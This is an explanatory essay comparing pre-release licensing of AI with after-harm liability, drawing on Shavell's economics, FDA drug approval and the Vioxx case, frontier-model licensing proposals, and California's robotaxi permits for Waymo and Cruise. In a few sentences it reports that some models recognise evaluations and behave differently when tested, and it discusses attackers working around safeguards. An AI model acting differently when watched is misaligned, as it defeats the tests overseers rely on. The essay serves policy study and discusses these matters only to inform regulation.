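# Evidence for licensing AI before release and for holding developers liable after harm

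## Approval before release and liability after harm

Licensing and liability are two ways for the law to control a risky activity. Under licensing, also called approval regulation, nobody may begin the activity until an authority approves it. Under tort liability, anyone may begin, but people who wrongfully harm others must compensate them, and the injured can sue to enforce this. Lawyers say that licensing acts ex ante (before the harm) and liability ex post (after it). A third tool is the disclosure duty, which requires people to publish or report safety information but not to get approval. Governments and courts are now trying all three on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Different evidence is available under each tool.

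A restaurant is subject to licensing, disclosure rules and tort liability. Licensing requires a fire inspector to approve the premises before it opens. Disclosure rules require its menu to list allergens, though no official approves the recipes. If a pan of oil catches fire and burns a diner, tort law lets the diner sue. The inspector has to assess the risk before any fire happens, using evidence such as the wiring and the exits. The court can consider the diner's injury, the maintenance records and the cook's testimony, but it can't undo the burn.

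In *liability for accidents*, the Harvard legal economist Shavell (2008) describes the two main forms of tort liability. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm he causes, however careful he was. Under negligence, he pays only if he took less care than the courts require. Strict liability requires less evidence because a court needs to establish only the harm and its cause. In a negligence case, it must also determine how much care was appropriate and how much the defendant took. Negligence is nevertheless the usual rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. One drawback of relying on negligence is that it covers how carefully a firm carries out an activity but not how much of it the firm does, so a careful firm escapes liability even if it should have done less. Shavell also counts research and development among the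 behaviour that is hard to fit into a standard of care.

Whichever form applies, the claimant has to show both general causation, that a thing can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation, that it caused this particular harm. For example, a factory's discharge may be able to cause cancer even if one neighbour's cancer came from something else.

Approval before release and liability after harm overlap. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that tort liability also prevents harm, because a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care beforehand. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) distinguish when a rule applies from when somebody checks compliance. For example, a legislature could require a test before release but leave a court to determine whether the developer ran it, years later and only if something went wrong.

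### What each side of the release date can offer as evidence

Before release there are no injuries to count, so an authority relies on tests and forecasts. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as find an exploitable flaw in a piece of software. A safeguard test measures how well the model's protections against misuse hold up when people try to get around them. An uplift trial measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. The cleanest way to measure it is to assign people at random to work with or without the model, so that the groups differ only by chance and in their access to the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word presupposes an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

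A model's uplift does not always match its capability. A model can do very well alone but add little for novices who cannot carry out its instructions. Experts who catch a model's mistakes may gain a lot from it even if it does poorly alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends that developers measure people alone, the model alone and people with the model, and publish all the scores with their margins of error in the system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks.

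In pre-release testing, bad results are more informative than good ones. If testers get a model to do something dangerous, they have shown that it can. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, the testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have recognised the test. Some models can now tell evaluation from real use and behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a release about the scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs.

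*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) goes further and argues that even sophisticated risk classifications cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use, so the law needs stronger tools for responding after harm occurs. That seems right for harms nobody has thought of, but the argument is weaker against testing for dangers that people can name in advance, such as help with a weapon. Curl and Rozenshtein add that prevention is most valuable when harm is irreversible or happens too fast for a remedy to help, though it risks restricting too much when a technology has so many uses.

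After release, evidence comes from incident reports, usage records and lawsuits. An incident is an event, after or outside testing, in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it, and incident reports are the most direct record of such events. Usage records contain what users asked and what the model answered. Lawsuits add internal documents through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant material. Discovery can also bring pre-release tests into court. A worrying test result that a licensing authority would use to predict harm can then serve, in a negligence case, as evidence of what the developer knew and how much care it took.

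Curl and Rozenshtein note that platforms suspected of causing psychological harm often have exclusive control of the behavioural data that would show whether they did. For some harms, no one holds the full record. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, give the example of an attacker who uses a generative AI tool to find a software flaw and write malware to exploit it. The victim may never learn that AI was involved.

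Schwarcz and Wolff expect liability to generate less knowledge than its supporters hope, citing the history of cyber insurance. For years most organisations had to report only breaches of personal data, so they did not disclose other attacks. Insurers began by covering data breaches because state reporting laws had produced some figures on them. The insurers failed to foresee the surge in ransomware claims of 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Their own claims files also had gaps, because the lawyers who oversaw investigations sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, in case it surfaced in litigation. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore suppress evidence that the court would need. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that reporting duties should come first. Their case is strongest for rare or hidden harms, and they accept that car crashes,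 which are visible and frequent, give insurers enough data.

### Who must prove what, and how firmly

Legal decisions must often be made when the evidence is inconclusive. The burden of proof determines which side then loses. In a civil suit, the person who sues normally bears it. The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be. The ordinary civil standard is "more likely than not", and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. As the legal publisher Nolo explains, the standard tends to be higher when the consequences are more serious. That pattern protects the person who faces the penalty, but it doesn't transfer easily to a dangerous product, where the gravest consequences may fall on people outside the proceedings.

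Suppose that releasing a model has a 5% chance of causing $20 billion of harm, and that a delay would remove the danger at a cost of $600 million. The expected harm is $1 billion, so delay is the better choice by $400 million. Whether the release goes ahead, however, depends on who has the burden of proof and what they must show. If the government must prove that harm is more likely than not, 5% falls far short of 50% and the release goes ahead. If the developer must show that the risk is below 1%, it cannot, and the rule forbids the release.

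Neither threshold is based on the costs of delay or harm. In this example, delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds 3%, which is $600 million divided by $20 billion. The government-must-prove rule therefore permits every release with a risk between 3% and 50%, all of which should be delayed, and the developer-must-show rule blocks releases with a risk between 1% and 3% that should go ahead. Wrongly permitting a release can cost up to about $9.4 billion more, in expectation, than delaying it, while wrongly blocking one costs at most $400 million. A smaller potential harm or a more expensive delay would narrow or reverse that gap, so the example doesn't show that stricter rules are better in general.

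Comparing the two rules mixes differences in who must prove something and in what they must prove. To isolate the first, suppose the threshold is 3% under both rules and experts can say only that the risk is between 0.5% and 10%. A government that must show the risk is above 3% fails, so the model is released. A developer that must show the risk is below 3% also fails, so the model is not released. The vaguer the tests, the more the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The burden also affects who wants better tests, because poor testing blocks a release when the developer has the burden and protects it when the government does.

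Legislators can also shift part of the burden of proof to the developer with a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court accepts as true unless the other side disproves it. For instance, once a victim shows that a model gave the attacker instructions, a statute might presume that the model contributed to the attack unless the developer proves otherwise.

### Shavell's four factors

The standard economic account of when to regulate and when to rely on lawsuits comes from Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984. Shavell identified four considerations: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*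 (1983), he modeled the first three mathematically.

Shavell illustrates the role of knowledge in the companion paper with a man who chops down a tree in his backyard and hits his neighbour's garage. No agency could know much about that tree and that garage, so it makes sense to leave the decision to the owner and make him pay for a mistake. Judging environmental and health risks, however, may take medical or ecological expertise that an agency is better placed to assemble. Frontier models seem to fit both cases, because the developer knows its model and test results far better than any official, while a government may know more about who is trying to build a weapon.

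An injurer who cannot pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof, and liability gives such a party too little reason to take care. In an AI example from the magazine Noema, a system that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker, and any deaths beyond that point would make no difference to the company's finances. Liability also deters less when the harm is hard to trace to its source, appears only after many years, or is spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile.

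Liability costs less to run than regulation, at least in theory. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, imagines a $2,000 sprinkler system that cuts a restaurant's long-term risk of fire from 4% to 1%, where a fire does $100,000 of harm. A restaurant without sprinklers expects to pay $4,000 in damages, so the negligence rule is enough to make it install them. If a check costs $500, a regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court checks only after a fire, and only 1% of restaurants with sprinklers have one, so the average cost is $5 per restaurant. The comparison assumes that a court's inquiry costs no more than an inspector's visit, but real litigation is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar victims receive. Still, an inquiry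 would have to cost $50,000 before the two systems cost the same. For frontier models this factor probably matters least, since there are few developers to inspect.

In the model of joint use, a party spends an amount *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as spending rises, and an accident does harm *h*. The socially best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under liability, the party instead minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance that someone sues and *y* is what the party owns. If *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, it spends too little. Under regulation, the regulator can't see each party's *h*, so it sets one standard suited to the average, which is too strict for the safer parties and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

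In Shavell's numerical example, the possible harm from an accident is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000, and the best standard when regulation is used alone is to require $86.12 of spending on care. The results for three levels of assets and of the threat of suit are as follows.

| Assets and chance of suit | Better tool if used alone | Best required spending with both | Parties the requirement affects |
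|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000; 90% | Liability | $70 | Those who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000; 65% | Liability | $76 | Those who would cause less than about $31,000 |
| $60,000; 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

Using regulation and liability together is best in the upper two rows because liability makes the more dangerous parties spend more than the regulator requires. The regulator can then relax the standard to relieve the safer parties, and the others will still spend more than the minimum. In the bottom row, liability adds nothing. A party with $60,000 and an even chance of escaping suit never expects to pay more than $30,000 for an accident, which is too little to make it spend more than the required amount. If every victim sues and every injurer can pay in full, liability alone is best. Most real activities fall between these extremes, so using both is usually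 best in the model.

How far this applies to frontier models is uncertain. A regulator supervising only a handful of firms could examine each one instead of setting a uniform standard, which removes much of the objection to regulation in Shavell's model. But the model also assumes that the regulator knows how harms are distributed across the parties and that each party knows its own *h*, and nobody has comparable figures for frontier models. In an extension of the model, the regulator has information about the danger that the parties lack. The required standard then rises if the parties underestimate the risk and falls, even to zero, if they overestimate it.

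Joint use also means that a developer can still be sued after approval. Shavell defends this on grounds of cost, arguing that courts can examine conduct in more detail than an inspector can because they look only at cases where harm occurred, and that compliance with regulation should not block a negligence claim. A safe harbour, which protects developers from liability if they meet a stated standard, gives up some of this detailed review by courts.

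Of the four factors in Shavell's model, knowledge of the risk depends on who has the evidence and who can understand it. The chance of suit also depends mostly on evidence, because victims cannot sue over harm they cannot trace, although thinly spread losses would deter them even with perfect proof. Running costs are partly the cost of gathering evidence. Evidence does not affect ability to pay, because it can show how large a harm might be but cannot give a company the assets to cover the loss. Disclosure duties are not in the model, but they would change knowledge of the risk and the chance of suit, though not ability to pay. The regulator could learn more about each developer's risk from published tests and incident reports, and victims could more easily find out whom to sue.

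## Drug approval and the proposals to copy it for AI

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) system for licensing medicines is the one people most often propose copying for AI. It grew out of two disasters. As Salvador recounts in *Certified Safe* (2024), an American company sold a liquid antibacterial drug in 1937 after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The drug contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, a 1962 law extended the period to 180 days and made firms prove that their drugs work.

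### How the FDA decides

Before testing a drug in people, a company sends the FDA its animal data, manufacturing information and trial plans. The agency has 30 days to review them and can put the trials on hold if, for example, they would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. The trials then run in phases. The typical figures below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research.

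| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Test for benefit and look for rarer side effects | 25–30% |

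On these figures, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Researchers give a drug to a larger group only after a smaller one has tolerated it, which limits the danger of the testing itself.

The company then applies for approval. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA must refuse if the tests do not show that the drug is safe for the use on its label, or if there is too little information to tell. It doesn't have to find the drug dangerous. The company must also supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works. That means adequate and well-controlled studies, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could responsibly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. Unlike "more likely than not", which specifies a probability, this standard of proof specifies a kind of evidence, so patient testimonials would not meet it, however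 many there were.

The burden of proof mattered in *Warner-Lambert v. Heckler*, a dispute over a group of enzyme drugs, because the manufacturers had to show that the drugs worked even if nobody proved them useless. The manufacturers' experts testified that the studies showed the drugs worked, and the FDA's experts disagreed. According to the court's opinion on Justia, an administrative judge reviewed each study in 1981, found that none was adequate and well controlled, and ruled that the manufacturers had not met their burden.

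When the FDA turns down an application, it sends the company a letter describing the deficiencies. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, the company can fix them and resubmit, withdraw the application or ask for a hearing, so a refusal can in practice amount to a demand for more evidence.

### One pivotal trial or two

For decades the FDA generally interpreted "substantial evidence" as two pivotal trials, the large controlled trials on which it bases an approval. A 1997 law confirmed that one trial could be enough if the company added confirmatory evidence, such as results in a related disease or data on how the drug acts in the body. One trial is now the default. Prasad and Makary (2026) announced the change in February, when Makary was the agency's commissioner, in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. In June the FDA issued a revised, nonbinding draft of *Demonstrating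 Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

Under the new default, a company relying on one trial will generally need either a "highly persuasive" trial or "strong" confirmatory evidence, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The default also formalises what was already common. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one.

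The case for requiring two trials is statistical. At the usual threshold, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial, but only 2.5% of 2.5%, or about 0.06%, of appearing to work in two. Requiring a second trial can also keep out good drugs. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 300 work, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. Requiring one success would let through 270 working drugs and about 18 useless ones. Requiring two would let through 243 working drugs and, on average, less than one useless one. The second requirement therefore keeps out about 17 useless drugs, but also 27 good ones. It also adds the expense of another pivotal trial, which Prasad and Makary estimate can cost $30 million to $150 million.

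Prasad and Makary argue that companies now understand the biology well enough to weed out most useless drugs by other means. But the European Medicines Agency's leaders argued in September 2026 against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a trade column. According to the column, studies after approval now provide some of the evidence that the second trial used to provide. The FDA is in effect accepting less evidence before approval and relying more on evidence gathered afterward.

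### What 3,000 patients can miss

Even a flawless trial can say little about rare side effects. Suppose a side effect strikes each patient independently with probability *p*. The chance that all *n* patients in a trial escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read reports of zero complications, provided *n* is above 30.

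If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 cases among a million users. If half of the 3,000 took a placebo, the rate could be as high as 1 in 500, because only 1,500 took the drug. Running one trial instead of two of the same size also doubles this upper limit. Latham & Watkins note that the FDA may therefore ask for a larger, longer or additional trial to collect safety data, even when one trial proves the benefit.

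The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999 on data from about 5,000 patients, which showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. The next year, results from VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, showed that 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, against 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx's maker, Merck, argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial had no placebo group to test this. APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial of whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps in about 2,600 people, later showed that Vioxx itself raised the risk. Patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, against 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

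An excess of about 7 events per 1,000 patient-years is not especially rare, so the number of patients was only part of the reason the harm was hard to detect. Heart attacks are common in older people, and doctors could not tell which ones Vioxx had caused. In APPROVe, the gap between Vioxx and placebo also became apparent only after 18 months. Even at APPROVe's average rates, a six-month trial with 1,500 patients per group would produce about 11 events on Vioxx and 6 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to FDA slides on safety data, trials typically have enough patients to measure the main benefits but not to evaluate risks.

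Monitoring after approval, by contrast, is better at detecting rare injuries than common ones. Companies must report serious, unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. An archived FDA *Guidance for Industry* notes that a single well-documented case can be a warning signal, particularly if the event is extremely rare without the drug. Such reports are much less useful for common injuries such as heart attacks.

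The FDA must withdraw a drug's approval, after offering a hearing, if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or means that its safety is no longer established. It can suspend approval immediately if there is an imminent hazard. Since 2007, partly because of Vioxx, it has also been able to order further studies and label changes.

### When approval blocks a lawsuit

FDA approval protects some makers from tort liability but not others. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The Supreme Court held that the patient could not use state law to argue that the design was unsafe. The court reasoned that the catheter had passed the FDA's full review for high-risk devices, and that the federal statute on medical devices bars states from adding different requirements. Patients can still sue under state law if a maker broke the FDA's rules.

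In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a jury's award to a musician who lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The drug statute has no clause like the one for devices, and the company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. A drug company can defeat such a claim by showing that the FDA, fully informed, would have rejected the stronger warning. Makers of generic drugs, who must copy the original label, are largely safe from claims about warnings. Some states have gone further. Michigan, for example, shielded makers of FDA-approved drugs from most product lawsuits from 1996 to 2024.

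The two rulings rest on different statutes, but the majorities also differed on who has the better evidence. The *Riegel* majority worried that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device helped. The *Wyeth* majority stressed that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, especially after approval, and that lawsuits uncover unknown hazards.

The Vioxx litigation partly supports *Wyeth*. A memo that lawyers obtained helped establish that the published report of VIGOR had left out three heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. It was harder to prove that the drug had injured a particular patient. In APPROVe, events were 1.92 times as frequent on Vioxx as on placebo, so the drug caused roughly 48% of the events among patients taking it (0.92 of every 1.92). For a patient with no other evidence, a 48% probability is just short of the "more likely than not"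 standard, although the drug had plainly injured a great many people. Merck agreed in 2007 to settle most of the claims for $4.85 billion. The settlement replaced individual proof of cause with simpler criteria, such as a heart attack or stroke and the receipt of at least 30 pills.

### What the AI proposals would require

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) treat licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside a supervisory authority that can penalise violations. Before release, a developer would test its model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, roughly whether it behaves as intended. Outside experts would also examine the model. The results would determine whether the developer could release it and with what safeguards. Important new findings after release would trigger another assessment. The proposal does not settle how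 dangerous a model must be to be refused release.

*Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, proposes licensing AI used in high-risk fields rather than the most capable models. Before deployment, a firm would have to show that its system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The burden of proof would fall on the firm, as it does with drugs.

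Salvador proposes the most detailed procedure, based mainly on how the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft types. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The application would include forecasts of the model's capabilities and verification of its security measures. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for that model, and the developer would design experiments to show that the model meets each one. After checking the results, the regulator would set the conditions for deploying the model. Salvador concedes that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for them, and that a developer might use an unapproved model internally.

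The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell point out that the product is hard to define, that the harms are deeply uncertain and can spread beyond the user, and that many parties build and deploy a model. Several bills in Congress would introduce licensing in some form. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule it out, but they expect regulators to need better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation.

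### Where the analogy breaks down

Drug regulators judge whether a product is safe for the use on its label, at a stated dose. A general-purpose model has no such label, and the same model may be used to draft a contract or look for software flaws. Malgieri and Pasquale's approach partly solves this by licensing AI for particular fields. That works for a hiring tool but less well for weapons advice, which no developer would list as an intended use. Anderljung and colleagues would test for such dangers directly. Drug approval doesn't confine use to the label either, because doctors may prescribe drugs for uses the FDA never approved. But a doctor still stands between the drug and the patient, and most chatbot users have no such intermediary.

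Adversarial users are a harder problem. By the rule of three, if 3,000 attempts to get round a model's safeguards all fail, the success rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but only for attempts like those tested. Attackers search for a method that works and may share it, after which the old estimate is useless. Even a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 successes a day for a popular product that faced 10 million attempts a day.

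AI testing has one large advantage over drug trials because a developer can run millions of automated attempts without hurting anyone. If three million attempts in a row failed, the bound would fall to one in a million. However, unlike a drug, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

A developer may update an AI model several times in the two or six months that the FDA allows itself to review most resubmitted drug applications. Anderljung and colleagues propose repeating the risk assessment when significant new information appears, and Salvador proposes attaching continuing safety duties to the approval. Neither proposal requires a full review of every change, but a regulator would still need a way to tell which changes matter.

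The FDA's reasons for accepting one drug trial are reasons against a light test for AI. Prasad and Makary would accept one trial because scientists often understand how a drug works, but they say the agency may still require more when the mechanism is "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific". Those words fairly describe a frontier model, so by the same logic a licensing authority should want several independent evaluations and be wary of a developer's explanation of why its model is safe.

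The FDA also weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, and accepts more uncertainty about whether a drug works when patients are badly ill and have no alternative. The frontier-model proposals focus on risks. Without an estimate of the benefits, a regulator can only judge whether the risk is low enough, and might block a model that would do far more good than harm. Randomised trials of uplift could measure some benefits as well as some risks, but they would miss most harm to people outside the trial.

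Withdrawal is also less dependable for AI than for drugs. In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the poisonous medicine, and they recovered the 234 gallons that remained. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. For a downloadable model, testing before release therefore has to prevent much of the harm that monitoring and withdrawal prevent with drugs.

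When critics complain that the tests are too weak, supporters of licensing can reasonably reply that requiring evidence can improve it. Drug companies had much less reason to run careful trials before the law demanded them. Salvador also notes that there are few frontier models to examine and that requiring approval would force developers to share what they know. But drug regulators could build on the controlled trial, which already existed in 1962. AI has no equally established test, so putting the burden of proof on developers now could block safe models too.

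## Driverless car permits in California

California already licenses one kind of AI system. A company that wants to run driverless taxis there must get permits in stages, and the state can suspend or narrow them if the cars perform badly on the road. The FDA also monitors drugs after approving them, but it expects trials to settle most questions before approval, whereas California gets much of its evidence for allowing wider use from limited public use.

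Two agencies issue permits for driverless cars in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger transport, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* requires a company to have the matching DMV permit first.

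| Stage | DMV permit | CPUC permit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Testing with a driver | Pilot, free rides only |
| Testing with nobody at the wheel | Driverless testing | Driverless pilot, free rides only |
| Commercial service | Deployment | Deployment, paid rides |

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, took nine years to pass through these stages. It began testing with safety drivers in 2014 and received its driverless testing permit in October 2018, according to a California DMV release. In November 2022 the CPUC let it offer free driverless rides, and in August 2023 it let Waymo charge for them in San Francisco. Driving on freeways required a further approval, which the CPUC gave in March 2024, according to the newsletter article *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*.

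### What a company must submit

The California DMV tightened its rules in April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the maker of an ordinary-sized car must now complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to deploy a driverless service. The maker must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

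The California DMV's rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also require records from the previous year, including collisions, hard braking and cars that got stuck. The test miles must cover the places and conditions in which the company plans to operate, and the company must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves anywhere else. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the safety case.

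A company with a permit must apply again if it makes any of seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. For most cars, the new application requires at least 25,000 more test miles and an updated safety case. A regulator of AI models could use a similar list to decide which updates need a new review.

Applicants must also prove that they can pay damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. An earlier version of the California DMV's testing rules set the amount at $5 million. Licensing supports liability in this case by keeping companies that could not pay a court judgment off the road, though $5 million would cover only a small share of the damages from a crash that injured many people.

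Companies must keep reporting after approval. The new DMV rules require data on miles driven, collisions, system failures and immobilised cars, and companies that carry paying passengers send the CPUC quarterly reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes.

### How many miles would prove safety

Fifty thousand miles is very little beside what a statistical proof of safety would take. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated the distance. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, with miles in place of patients, a fleet must drive this far without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers:

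3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death during that driving, whoever caused it, would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers usually takes much longer than showing that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock worked through the same questions for injuries and crashes, which are more common.

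| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if it has none at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if it is in truth 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

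The distances in the last row give the fleet an 80% chance of passing the test. They shrink quickly as the fleet's safety advantage grows, so a company with far safer cars could prove their advantage from injury data within a few years. But even the shortest distance for injuries is 78 times the 50,000 miles that California requires at each stage. The required mileage can reveal gross faults, but it is too short to establish that a car is as safe as a human driver.

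### Waymo's record

Waymo has since driven about the distance in the RAND calculation. Waymo found that over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were in about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

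Waymo's crash count comes from its reports to NHTSA and includes crashes that other people caused. The human figure comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas. Waymo's analysts left out freeways, gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that last adjustment, which favors Waymo, the reduction would still be about 74%, and the reduction in crashes that set off an airbag was 82% with no such adjustment. A more serious limit is that the human average includes people who were drunk or looking at a phone, so the comparison doesn't establish that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person.

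The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, independently reached a similar result. Its researchers examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, keeping only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

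These results don't show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, and a fleet with the same rate would have about a 5% chance of causing none. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths and acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. Deaths have probably fallen too, but that is inferred from the fall in serious injuries. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, since it includes motorcycles, freeways and country roads. The 5% figure assumes a fixed failure rate, but Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software.

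### Two decisions made on incidents

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, reached the last stage before Waymo did. The CPUC gave Cruise California's first driverless pilot permit in June 2021 and the first driverless deployment permit a year later. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

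The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials video only up to the first stop and had not disclosed the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators but that internet problems had probably interfered, and that the employees had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. It never ran a driverless service in California again, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

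The crash was good evidence that the car could fail to recognise a person trapped under it, but a single crash, which a human driver started, is almost no evidence about a fleet's injury rate. The missing footage also gave officials reason to doubt other reports, because California relies on logs and video that the companies hold. The DMV could stop the service within days of seeing the video, while the injured woman might have waited months to get it through a lawsuit.

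The decision on Waymo involved no injury. In May 2026 a Bay Area passenger described a Waymo speeding through a closed stretch of freeway among construction trucks (SFist, 2026). Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in closed construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. After freeway rides resumed, three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 in November, and another appeared to try to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

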